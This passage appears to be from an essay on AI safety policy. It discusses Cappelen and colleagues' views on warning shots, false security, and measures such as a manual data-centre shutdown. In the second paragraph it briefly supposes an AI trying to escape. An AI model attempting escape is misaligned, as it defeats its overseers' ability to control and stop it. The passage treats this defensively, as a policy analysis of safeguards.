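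Cappelen and colleagues agree about the village but doubt that AI disasters are so independent. Destroying the village might have led the town to protect itself, and an AI industry that looks safe might attract more investment and reach dangerous capabilities sooner. These problems of lost warnings and false security are real, but governments can reduce them by publishing reports of near misses and keeping limits on AI in place as defences improve.

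Some measures avoid most of the difficulty because they both help prevent harm and limit it. Cappelen and colleagues imagine fixing handles to the cliff, which make a fall less likely and which the climber can also grab if she falls. They accept that she might be better off with the handles even though she would climb higher. A manual shutdown at a data centre might similarly discourage an AI from trying to escape, and would limit the damage if it tried. The data centre's owner would still have to avoid treating the switch as permission to train a more dangerous system.
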